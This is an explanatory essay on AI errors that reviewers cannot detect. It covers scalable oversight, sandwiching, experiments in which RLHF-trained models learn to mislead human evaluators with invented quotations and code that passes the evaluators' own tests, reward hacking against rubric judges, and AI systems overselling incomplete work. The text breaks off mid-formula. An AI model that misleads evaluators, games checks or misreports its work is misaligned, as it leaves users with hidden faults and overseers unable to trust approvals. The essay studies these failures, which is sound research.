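# Errors in AI work that no one can check, and why they may leave governments with no event to respond to

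## How AI work is checked, and why checking may fail

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text and can then write prose, software and analysis on request. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models are called Claude, sell access to such models. People increasingly run them as agents, which take a goal in plain language, break it into steps and carry them out with other software. Programmers use agents to write whole pieces of software, and scientists use them to analyse data.

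Some AI work is wrong, so an evaluator has to judge it before people rely on it. The evaluator may be a person, a set of automatic tests, a second model, or an institution such as a scientific journal. AI safety researchers have worried for about a decade that evaluators will lack the time or expertise to catch subtle errors and will approve work that contains them. This could also be a political problem, because governments often learn that a product is dangerous when something visibly goes wrong, and an error that no one catches may never lead to such an event.

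### In training and in use

Evaluators judge AI work at two points, the first of which is during training. After its first round of training, a model can continue a text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user wants, so developers adjust it with feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. No company can hire enough people to rate every answer, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers by predicting how people would rate them. Training then pushes the main model towards answers that score well. Because the scores reflect what raters marked as better, which may differ from what is true, they are one reason trained models can make errors that reviewers miss.

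Where a computer can test the answer, developers often replace the human rating with an automatic check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Such checks can usually show that an answer is wrong, but not that it is right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives three examples: short tests for code, explicit constraints such as a required format, and a language model that searches an answer for mistakes. Each looks for something that a correct answer must have, so an answer that fails is wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong in some way the check doesn't cover. For example, a sorting program might handle all ten lists in its test suite but crash on an empty list.

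The later judgement is made during use, when a programmer accepts a change to the code or a scientist accepts an analysis. An agent's users can check more than the finished product. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes three ways of supervising an agent: setting its limits before it starts, watching while it works, and reconstructing afterwards what it did. Their fieldwork was at a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. An agent there could appear to have finished a task, and only closer review would reveal a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference. Passi and Singh also point out that an agent that is right most of the time can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because its users relax.

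Agents often ask for permission before they act, but people who see such requests all day develop "approval fatigue" and click yes without paying much attention, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). This position paper collects other people's studies and adds no experiment of its own. It cites a finding that experienced developers tend to assume code is correct once it has passed its tests, but passing a one-sided check does not show that the code is correct.

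Cost is a reason to use machines for both kinds of judgement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, assumes that careful human oversight of every action by a very powerful model will be too expensive in training, and even more so in use. The usual remedy is a cheaper AI judge, such as a reward model during training or a monitor afterwards. The paper acknowledges that cheap judges will be less accurate than expensive oversight and usually weaker than the systems they watch. It says a limited amount of expensive oversight will probably be enough for the average case, and that rare failures are a greater concern.

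### When checking is easier than producing

This might still work out well, because checking is often much easier than producing. Solving a hard sudoku can take an hour, but checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose solutions a computer can verify efficiently. Scientific American's *The Math Mystery That Connects Sudoku, Flight Schedules and Protein Folding* explains for lay readers the open question of whether every such problem can also be solved efficiently. Most people's experience suggests that finding a solution is harder than checking one.

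Developers already train models on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. In the training system that *RLVE* (2025) describes, a program takes a complete sudoku grid, blanks out some cells, gives the puzzle to a model and checks the answer against the rules, without ever having to solve a puzzle itself. In principle, developers can use the same method to train models on problems that people cannot easily solve, while still being able to check the answers.

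Checking an answer can remain easier than finding one even when the work gets difficult. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted how many times models had to use search tools to answer a research question, and how many times to confirm a proposed answer. Confirming took fewer searches on most tasks, and its advantage grew with the difficulty of the question. This is evidence that harder work is not automatically harder to check.

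The same paper puts software security at the opposite extreme. Writing a program may be fairly simple, while showing that it has no security holes can take a full audit or a mathematical proof. Anyone who finds a hole can demonstrate it by breaking in, and even a non-expert can see the result, but the claim that there are no holes covers every input an attacker might try. Optimists reply that AI reviewers can hunt for holes and leave people to confirm each one. That is a good answer for the holes the reviewers find, but it doesn't show how many they missed.

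Sometimes producing a result is easier than checking it. A computer can multiply two enormous prime numbers instantly, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to confirm, from the product alone, that it has exactly two prime factors.

Ten-year forecasts are hard to check for a different reason. Suppose an AI system predicts a city's flood losses over the next decade. A reviewer can check the data, method and arithmetic, but won't know whether the forecast was right for ten years, and by then the city will have either built flood defences or gone without them. Safety judgements are even harder to check. "This system will not cause serious harm" is a claim about situations that no one has tested. A year without serious harm is equally consistent with a safe system and an unsafe one that has not yet met the conditions in which it fails.

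*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) tries to make such distinctions exact. It calls a task fully verifiable if the question alone determines the answer. A task is ideally verifiable if some extra context settles the answer, as a certificate lets a clerk confirm a claim without investigating it again. On an unverifiable task, some disagreement about the right answer remains whatever the context, and no fixed checking procedure can be right every time. The flood forecast doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because the context that would settle it will exist only in ten years, too late for the decision.

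Research is also hard to check. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that even peer review often fails to show how much a research idea will matter, which only becomes clear with time. It also gives the standard explanation for models' uneven progress, which is that training with automatic checks favours tasks where good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart. If that is right, a model's record on checkable work is a poor guide to the quality of its other work.

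"Hard to check" is a loose label, then. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, another LessWrong post, compares it to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. For catching errors, it is important to separate checks that take too many resources from checks that the evaluator could not do with any amount of resources.

### Scalable oversight

Researchers used the term scalable oversight for the first of these problems and later for the second. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), whose running example is a robot that cleans an office. The robot's designers want to know how happy the user would be with the result after inspecting it for a few hours. Users can't spend that long on every training example, so the designers rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems pleased or whether there is visible dirt on the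 floor. A robot that learns only from visible dirt can do well by sweeping the mess under the rug.

The remedy that Amodei and colleagues discuss at most length is to show the robot its true score on only a small fraction of its attempts (they suggest a random 10% for a first, very simple experiment). The robot has to learn which easily measured signals predict that score, and when. In this version of the problem, the evaluator can recognize good work given enough time, so a large enough budget would solve the problem completely.

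*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. More time does not help much if the evaluator lacks the skill. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same distinction. It treats mistakes from haste or inattention as fixable, but lists as fundamental the problem that people can rate difficult work badly even with full information and plenty of time.

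Bowman and colleagues adopted an idea called sandwiching to study this problem while experts still know more than the models. Researchers pick a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. The ordinary people must get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the specialists then mark the result. In a simplified first trial, which used answer keys in place of specialists, participants either answered specialised exam questions or had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story. People who could talk to the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

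Those numbers are encouraging, but the study was very small, with five people per task and 100 questions each. The researchers also left out one person from each group who had done too well without help. A larger limitation, which Bowman and colleagues acknowledge, is that the design relies on experts to catch mistakes before the outside world does. When a task is beyond every available expert, no one can check the answers. Researchers have proposed ways around this, such as having two models argue before a human judge, but Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is no documented case of a leading laboratory using such a protocol in production. They expect the sheer volume of work, which was the 2016 problem, to overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too advanced for experts to follow.

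### How much work people already delegate

The best figures on how much code AI writes come from AI companies reporting on their own work, and these companies have an interest in looking productive. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put Anthropic's figure at 80%, and the company said human code review had become the constraint on its work. Nobody has measured the share across the software industry.

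A share of code is a crude measure, since it counts a routine line the same as a design decision. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since called his company's number "like meaningless" because AI now influences all the code its engineers touch. In the same interview, summarised in Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*, he said that rollbacks, in which developers restore an older version after something breaks, had fallen by a third. This is a point in favour of AI-written code, but developers roll back code when they notice a fault, so the figure has little bearing on faults that go unnoticed.

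Anthropic has published a figure that comes closer to measuring delegated judgement. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can do all three without understanding the work.

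The one close look by outsiders came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic and concluded in November that development there was going about twice as fast as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, with two caveats. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, and METR's index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement. METR also found that Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants.

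Scientists also delegate work to AI, though the figures again come from Anthropic itself. In about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026, data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions in Claude's general products and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026). Session counts don't measure how many published results depend on the output or how carefully anyone checked it.

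### The argument in four steps

Heavy delegation by itself proves no harm. People have always relied on work they could not check, from bridges to blood tests, and other safeguards usually caught enough of the mistakes. The case for thinking that AI work could turn out differently is a chain, and each step needs its own evidence:

1. Some errors in AI work cannot be checked. With the time, tools and skill available, the evaluator is no more likely to reject the flawed work than sound work.
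2. Such errors reach use. Nothing looks wrong, so people accept the work and build further code, research or policy on top of it.
3. Their damage is diffuse, delayed and hard to attribute. Many people each lose a little, the losses show up late, and by then there are several other plausible explanations.
4. Governments therefore get no event to respond to: no crash, no identifiable victims, and no date on which the harm began.

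## What it means for an error to be uncheckable

Whether someone can catch an error depends on who is looking, what they can spend and when they have to decide. An error is uncheckable for a given evaluator, with a given budget and by a given date, if that evaluator is no more likely to reject the work with the error in it than without it. In symbols, the condition is roughly:

P(reject | error) ≤ P(reject | no error)

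When a reviewer is as likely to approve work that contains an error as work that doesn't, her approval is no evidence that the work is free of the error. Suppose that 10% of a company's AI-written analyses contain a certain error, and that a reviewer rejects one analysis in five whether or not the error is there. Of the analyses she accepts, 10% still contain it. Her miss rate, the share of flawed analyses she accepts, is 80%. Another reviewer could have the same miss rate and still be of some use. If he rejects 20% of the flawed analyses but only 2% of the sound ones, the flawed share among those he accepts falls to about 8%. A high miss rate alone therefore doesn't make an error uncheckable.

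An error that one evaluator can't check may be easy for another to catch. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes a small test that used six sound dossiers of evidence about computer networks and four flawed copies of each. Each copy had one defect, such as an outdated snapshot or a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a device. Two AI models acting as reviewers accepted all 30 dossiers, while a simple rule-based program accepted only the six sound ones. The researchers had written the program for exactly those four defects, so its success doesn't show that such programs are better reviewers in general. But the defects were detectable from the dossiers, and the AI reviewers' approval was no evidence that a dossier was free of them.

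Whether someone can check for an error depends on their tools as well as their time. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people judged whether AI agents had completed tasks on the web, then read an AI judge's reasoning and could change their verdicts. One person had accepted an agent's choice of listing because its filtering looked methodical, then learned from the AI judge's reasoning that a cheaper listing was still visible in the results. People agreed with the AI judge more after reading its reasoning. Some of that increase may be deference, but anyone can confirm a cheaper listing by looking at the results.

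### Four degrees

An error is uncheckable in the mildest degree when the evaluator could find it but lacks the time or money to look. An engineer might need a month to find a fault in a program but have only an afternoon. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robots' performance, describes a trade-off between cost and credibility that AI developers also face when they choose a cheaper AI judge. In principle, more money would solve this problem.

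Sometimes only a rarer kind of expert could find the error. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), thinks average workers hired online for small tasks would struggle to evaluate new string theory research, even with AI assistance. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how well language models solved and checked different kinds of problems. It found that some tasks, unlike sudokus, take essentially the same knowledge to check as to solve. On such tasks, the supply of experts limits how much work anyone can check.

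Other errors can be checked only later, by their outcomes. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines an AI system that finds a cancer on a scan where no human can see one. Doctors would mark this as a mistake. If the patient develops a diagnosable cancer a year later, someone could go back and find that the system was right, though Manheim doubts that anyone would bother. Waiting for the outcome can also be dangerous. Charlie Griffin of the UK government's AI Security Institute points out in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that the most informative test of a decision is often to carry it out in full and see what happens. If the decision was to give a patient a new drug, the patient may die before the doctors learn that it was wrong.

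The most extreme uncheckable errors are those that no human could find by examining the work, whatever the budget. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests that future AI research may rest on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns learned from vast amounts of data. This is a prediction, and the paper gives no existing example. Such a case will also be difficult to recognise, because an argument that no one has followed may just be one that no one has had time to work through.

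When people can't check an output directly, they may still have other evidence about whether it is right. Chess grandmasters can no longer grade the moves of the best chess programs, but people can rank the programs by having them play each other, as Manheim notes. People can also judge how the work was made. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* distinguishes verifying an output from verifying the process that produced it. Most people trust a calculator on sums they have never checked because calculators have been right on the sums people did check. The same inference is sound for an AI system only to the extent that the work people could check resembles the work they couldn't.

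### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some kinds of work are more likely than others to contain uncheckable errors. Bowkis and colleagues describe a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy tasks in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The terms come from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. On a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree.

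A fuzzy task may still be easy to supervise. Writing a rule for whether a photograph contains a bus is very hard, but almost anyone can tell by looking. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" for one that lacks clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Asking more reviewers would help if their mistakes were random, but reviewers who share a mistake will keep agreeing with each other. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves, despite having no good evidence for it. A larger committee of physicists in 1880 would probably have accepted it too. Physicists changed their minds only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

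Crisp work can also contain uncheckable errors, such as a bug that a particular set of tests doesn't cover. A better test would usually catch these errors, but nobody knows how to write one for hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. AI reviewers show a similar pattern. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), one AI verifier was wrong on 5.9% of checks of literal figures and 16.2% of checks of accounting logic and conventions.

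Researchers disagree about how much important work is hard to supervise. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic. He compares much alignment research to ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He worries more about conceptual questions that no experiment or proof can settle. Bowkis and colleagues answer that even research that looks clear-cut is full of judgement calls. For example, a researcher who has an AI system search another model for dangerous behaviour must decide which behaviours count, how to set up the test and how to interpret an ambiguous result.

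Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. He expects that researchers can get around this by making more of their work measurable. When a reader raised the judgement calls inside crisp tasks, he replied that most of them arguably don't matter much. Griffin asks whether progress on measurable goals brings progress on goals that are hard to measure. No one has settled this, and the answer makes a large difference to how common uncheckable errors will be.

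### Missed mistakes, visible failures and sabotage

Most errors that reviewers miss are checkable. A tired editor who overlooks a wrong date would usually have caught it. Better working conditions or one more reader would help with such errors, but not with an uncheckable error, which looks the same to the editor as correct work.

A failure is less troubling when people know about it. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between researchers who know they have found no way to make the next AI system safe and researchers who wrongly believe they have succeeded. Those who know they have failed can at least decide not to release the system.

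Some questions have no agreed answer. Two people may know everything about a proposal to replace an old theatre with flats and still disagree because they value different things. In the mathematics of *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, whether an answer to such a question is correct depends on the evaluator. Work contains an uncheckable error only if it is wrong regardless of who judges it. In practice, uncheckable errors are easy to confuse with differences in values, because experts who disagree may not know whether the question has an answer they haven't found or has no answer.

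Sabotage means deliberately producing flawed work and hiding the flaw. Researchers worry that an AI system could do this in pursuit of a hidden objective, which they call scheming. The resulting errors may well be uncheckable, but errors can also be uncheckable without sabotage. *Deceptive failures short of full catastrophe* describes "camouflage" failures, in which training rewards a system for behaviour that gives people a false impression, although the system has no plan to deceive anyone. In a well-known example, a robot hand hovered over a ball instead of grabbing it.

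Some cases fall between honest mistakes and sabotage. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), a researcher at that AI safety organisation complains that AI systems oversell incomplete work and fail to mention problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This is worse than an honest mistake, but it need not involve any long-term plan. Honest mistakes and sabotage need different remedies. Even if developers could prove that a system never schemes, which would rule out sabotage, they would still not know whether its sincere work was correct.

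### Four cases

Code can pass every test and still fail on rare inputs, like the sorting program that crashes on an empty list. If the tests don't include an empty list, the program passes them just as a correct one would, so the error is uncheckable with those tests. An engineer with more time could find it, so it is uncheckable only in the mildest degree. Even tests that experts have written to grade AI systems have such gaps. In an audit described in *Veritas* (2026), the official tests for 6 of 66 tasks in the Terminal-Bench 4.0 benchmark accepted corrupted work that was defective.

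Suppose an AI system analyses a drug trial and drops every blood reading above a certain level, because the laboratory's machine is known to produce false high readings. The rule sounds sensible, but the drug really did cause some of those readings. A statistician can rerun the analysis with the readings included and see that the drug now looks more dangerous, but she can't tell from that which version is right. If the hospital kept the blood samples, it can pay to test them again, though this may cost too much. If it threw them away, the error may be checkable only by its outcomes, after many more people have taken the drug.

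Automatic checks would probably not help, because they often look at the form of an analysis. *Veritas* describes a check that graded a survival analysis (a study of how long patients go before an event such as death) by searching the script for five text patterns. A single line of code that never runs was enough to pass the check.

An error in advice can be uncheckable because no one sees what would have happened under the rejected alternative. For example, a patient might recover slowly from surgery that an AI system recommended over medication. Medication might have worked faster, but waiting won't reveal whether it would have. A randomized trial could show which treatment is better on average, and could reveal that the system recommends surgery too often, but it wouldn't show that the system was wrong about this patient.

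Manheim describes the reverse problem. If an AI system knew better than the doctors, they would reject its best recommendations and never find out those were right. They would be more likely to reject correct advice than flawed advice, so their approval would be slight evidence that the advice was flawed.

**A theorem that humans cannot follow but a computer can check.** A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If the proof is long and strange enough, no mathematician reading unaided can check its steps, but the program will still reject a false one. This is the most hopeful of the four cases, because the evaluator doesn't need to understand the work. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. If someone leaves out a condition when translating the theorem, the program will approve a valid proof of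 the wrong statement. *Grading the Graders* (2026) makes the general point that a verification scheme's guarantee depends on whether its specification and evaluator are sound.

### Can an error that no one detects do harm?

An error can harm people even if no one can ever detect it. Suppose an AI system recommends a slightly excessive dose of a common drug, which raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 10 in 1,000 to 11 in 1,000. Among 100,000 patients on that dose, about 1,100 will have a heart attack in a year, instead of about 1,000. The extra 100 heart attacks are as painful and dangerous as the others, but neither the patients nor their doctors can tell which ones they are, and no one has a reason to suspect the dose.

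A comparison with similar patients on a lower dose would reveal the extra heart attacks, but only if such patients exist, someone keeps the records and someone thinks to compare them. The heart attacks happen whether or not anyone makes the comparison. Even if someone does, it may come years after the doctors had to choose a dose, in which case the error was uncheckable when they made that choice.

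The objection is right about errors that change nothing. A mistaken proof of a theorem that nobody uses is harmless, however long it goes unnoticed. The claim that undetected harm is everywhere is also easy to make and hard to refute. People who make that claim about AI work should be able to name a measurement, such as the rate of heart attacks at each dose, that would come out differently if they were wrong.

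## How training and review let through the errors evaluators miss

Training with human feedback teaches a model to produce answers that people approve of. This usually improves the model, because people mostly approve of correct answers. But a rater who overlooks an error scores the flawed answer as if it were correct, so the training does not discourage that error.

### How the selection works

Ratings depart from correctness in fairly regular ways. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, all of which a model can increase without becoming more accurate. Raters also tend to prefer answers that match the user's existing beliefs, according to research summarised in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

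*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the score that an AI judge gives as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is a judge's preference for anything other than quality, such as length or flattery. Random noise in the scores mostly cancels out over many answers, but bias remains in the average, so a model can raise its average score either by getting better or by appealing to the judge's biases. Researchers call the second route reward hacking when true quality stays flat or falls as the score rises.

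Training penalizes obvious errors, so they become rarer and subtle errors make up a larger share of those that remain. Training can also replace obvious errors with subtle ones. If a model can't find the right answer, a wrong answer that looks right scores better than one that looks wrong.

In an example with invented numbers, a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, each with at most one error. She catches 95% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, and she never rejects sound work.

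| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with an obvious error | 80 | 5 |
| Outputs with a subtle error | 20 | 25 |
| Flawed outputs she rejects | 78 | about 7 |
| Flawed outputs she accepts | 22 | about 23 |

The model has improved, and 970 of its outputs are now sound instead of 900. Anyone who judges it by the number of rejections will think it has improved far more, because rejections have fallen more than tenfold. But the people who use the accepted work receive as many flawed outputs as before, and if each does the same damage, the total harm is unchanged. The reviewer's miss rate has risen from 22% to about 76%, although she is as skilled as before.

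This result depends on the five extra subtle errors. If there were still only 20 after training, about 18 flawed outputs would get through, which is a small improvement. The break-even point is about 24. Removing obvious errors makes the remaining harm harder to see, but it doesn't increase the harm unless training also produces enough new subtle errors.

Real reviewers probably fall somewhere between 95% and 10%. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, after researchers had planted errors in some of the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. The errors were therefore checkable, but the experts still missed more than half of them. The experts also didn't always act when they disagreed with the system. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the system was wrong and 17% where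 it was right.

### An early experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They trained small language models, with about 7 billion parameters each, and had people judge the models' work from before and after the training.

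In one task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve puzzles. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that puzzle, an average of 34.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programming task, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward agreed with human verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost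 as well as people agreed with each other (0.63).

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Nobody told the evaluators which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and training signal | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
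|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task, but the evaluators approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The evaluators with an error rate of 58.5% did worse than a coin flip. Roughly half of the model's answers were right, so these evaluators must have rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. For them, with three minutes each, the wrong answers were uncheckable in the sense defined earlier.

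The evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's programs even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540). The trained model wrote more tangled code, which led them to rely on tests instead of reading it. It also made fewer of the errors they looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, an evaluator easily found the fault in the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% but passed every test the evaluator wrote. When answering the questions, the trained model invented quotations and statistics that evaluators found convincing.

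Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than chance on the new model's errors. Tools that catch sabotage may therefore do little to catch errors that arise from ordinary training.

### Flaws in the experiment

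Half of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original study's code and found that it cut each passage to 482 tokens during training, which left too little information to answer about 86–88% of the questions. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all, so it couldn't assess whether an answer was correct. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When they repeated the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter for about 98% of questions.

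They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. This seriously weakens the question-answering result, but it covers only one of the three settings, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations. They also ran the newer model with the original flaws restored. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return, so the missing text doesn't always produce it.

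The original researchers reply in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that hiding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read a long article. Raters are often that hurried, but a company that wanted a model to answer questions about a document would normally let the model read it.

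The programming result is more credible. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have favoured dense code that is hard to read, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the effect. This is the only fairly credible result left, and it comes from ten students and a small model.

The critics also accept the general claim that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users' feedback, which differs from paid raters' feedback. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. But a wrong answer that looks right is much harder for users to notice than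 flattery.

### Later experiments with AI judges

Several experiments in 2026 studied the same process with an AI judge in place of the human rater. The judge marks each answer against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and the model trains on the marks.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) did this with clinical advice. After training, the answers' coverage of relevant material rose by 5 points, but their appropriateness fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. Two judges from other model families then compared pairs of answers without seeing any rubric. One preferred the untrained model's answer in about two-thirds of the pairs, and the other preferred it in nearly all of them.

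A judge related to the one used in training recorded a smaller decline. This judge passed answers that an outside judge failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training, and on nearly half afterward. The increase looks a lot like the rise in wrong programs that Wen's students accepted. In both cases, training against one kind of evaluator made that evaluator less reliable at judging quality.

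A more accurate judge would only partly help. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that quality could fall even when the judge applied the rubric accurately, because the rubric left things out. On seven-point scales, the answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. A longer answer can cover more of the rubric's items, and a false statement does not lower the score if no item concerns it.

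*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks two judges' scores throughout training to address the possibility that the judges simply have different grading standards. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount will give higher scores throughout, but that can't explain why its scores rise while a stronger judge's fall. The paper also cautions that the stronger judge's scores are not ground truth.

Training can also make the score less informative. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), some answers earned high marks by claiming to be correct. At one stage of training, all eight of the model's answers received full marks on 41.2% of the prompts. When every answer gets full marks, the rubric score can't separate sound answers from flawed ones, so further training on it can't remove the remaining errors.

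These experiments show that selection against a judge happens with newer models and on practical tasks, but they are weaker evidence about people. Other AI judges detected the decline, so at least some of the damage was checkable, and a doctor might have noticed it too. Studies of people seem to be rarer. In November 2026, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* still named the 2024 experiment as the closest earlier result.

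### Four more reasons why AI errors may be hard to spot

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, list this selection as one of five reasons why errors in AI-generated alignment research may be harder to spot than those in human research. The other four would hold even if training didn't favour convincing mistakes, and they apply to many other kinds of work. All of them are arguments rather than measurements, and the researchers say that many of today's errors are still relatively easy to catch.

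**Unfamiliar mistakes.** Reviewers learn from experience which mistakes people tend to make, and AI systems may make different ones. Suppose an agent writes a test to find out whether another model is scheming, and saves it as "scheming_test.py". Even if the code is perfect, a model that sees the file's name can detect that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer would be unlikely to check for it. The fix is easy once someone points out the problem. Training will tend to remove bizarre mistakes first, because raters notice them, even though these could be the easiest unfamiliar mistakes for reviewers to catch.

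**Shared mistakes.** Copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers that training sets) and learned from the same data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 hospitals each hire an analyst, and each analyst independently has a 2% chance of misreading a certain kind of record. On average, two hospitals will get it wrong, and their results will look odd beside the other 98. If all the hospitals use the same model instead, there might be a 2% chance that every one of them gets it wrong. The average number of mistakes is the same, but comparing the hospitals no longer reveals them. AI reviewers may also share the mistake. Human analysts aren't fully independent either, since many went to the same schools and read the same textbooks, so the difference is one of degree.

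AI agents can produce research much faster than people can, so there are more errors in total and more pressure on reviewers to hurry. A reviewer with 40 hours a week for 100 reports can spend 24 minutes on each. With 1,000 reports, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is less time than Wen's readers had for a single question. Errors can also multiply when agents design the measures that other agents use, because a flaw in one measure affects all the later work meant to score well on it. People can avoid the problem of volume by refusing to use work that no one has reviewed properly, but then they give up much of the speed that made the AI system attractive.

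If AI research comes to depend on concepts people don't have, reviewers could reject every argument they don't understand. That would be safe, but it would also throw away correct discoveries. If they accept some of these arguments, they have to judge them by other signs, such as how well the parts they do understand fit together. Any feedback they give would then train the model to produce those signs.

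Bowkis and colleagues accept that people make undetected mistakes too, and that science has still progressed because later experiments exposed many of them. They think iteration works well where people can test ideas easily, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify with confidence.

### An economic model of checking

The problem of volume is partly about cost. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a mathematical model in which AI work keeps getting cheaper while checking still depends on scarce human experts. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) They derive their results from the model's assumptions, without using data.

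Imagine all tasks in a line from the easiest to automate to the hardest, numbered from 0 to 1. In the simpler version of the model, each task *i* has two costs:

cost to automate = *i* / *K*

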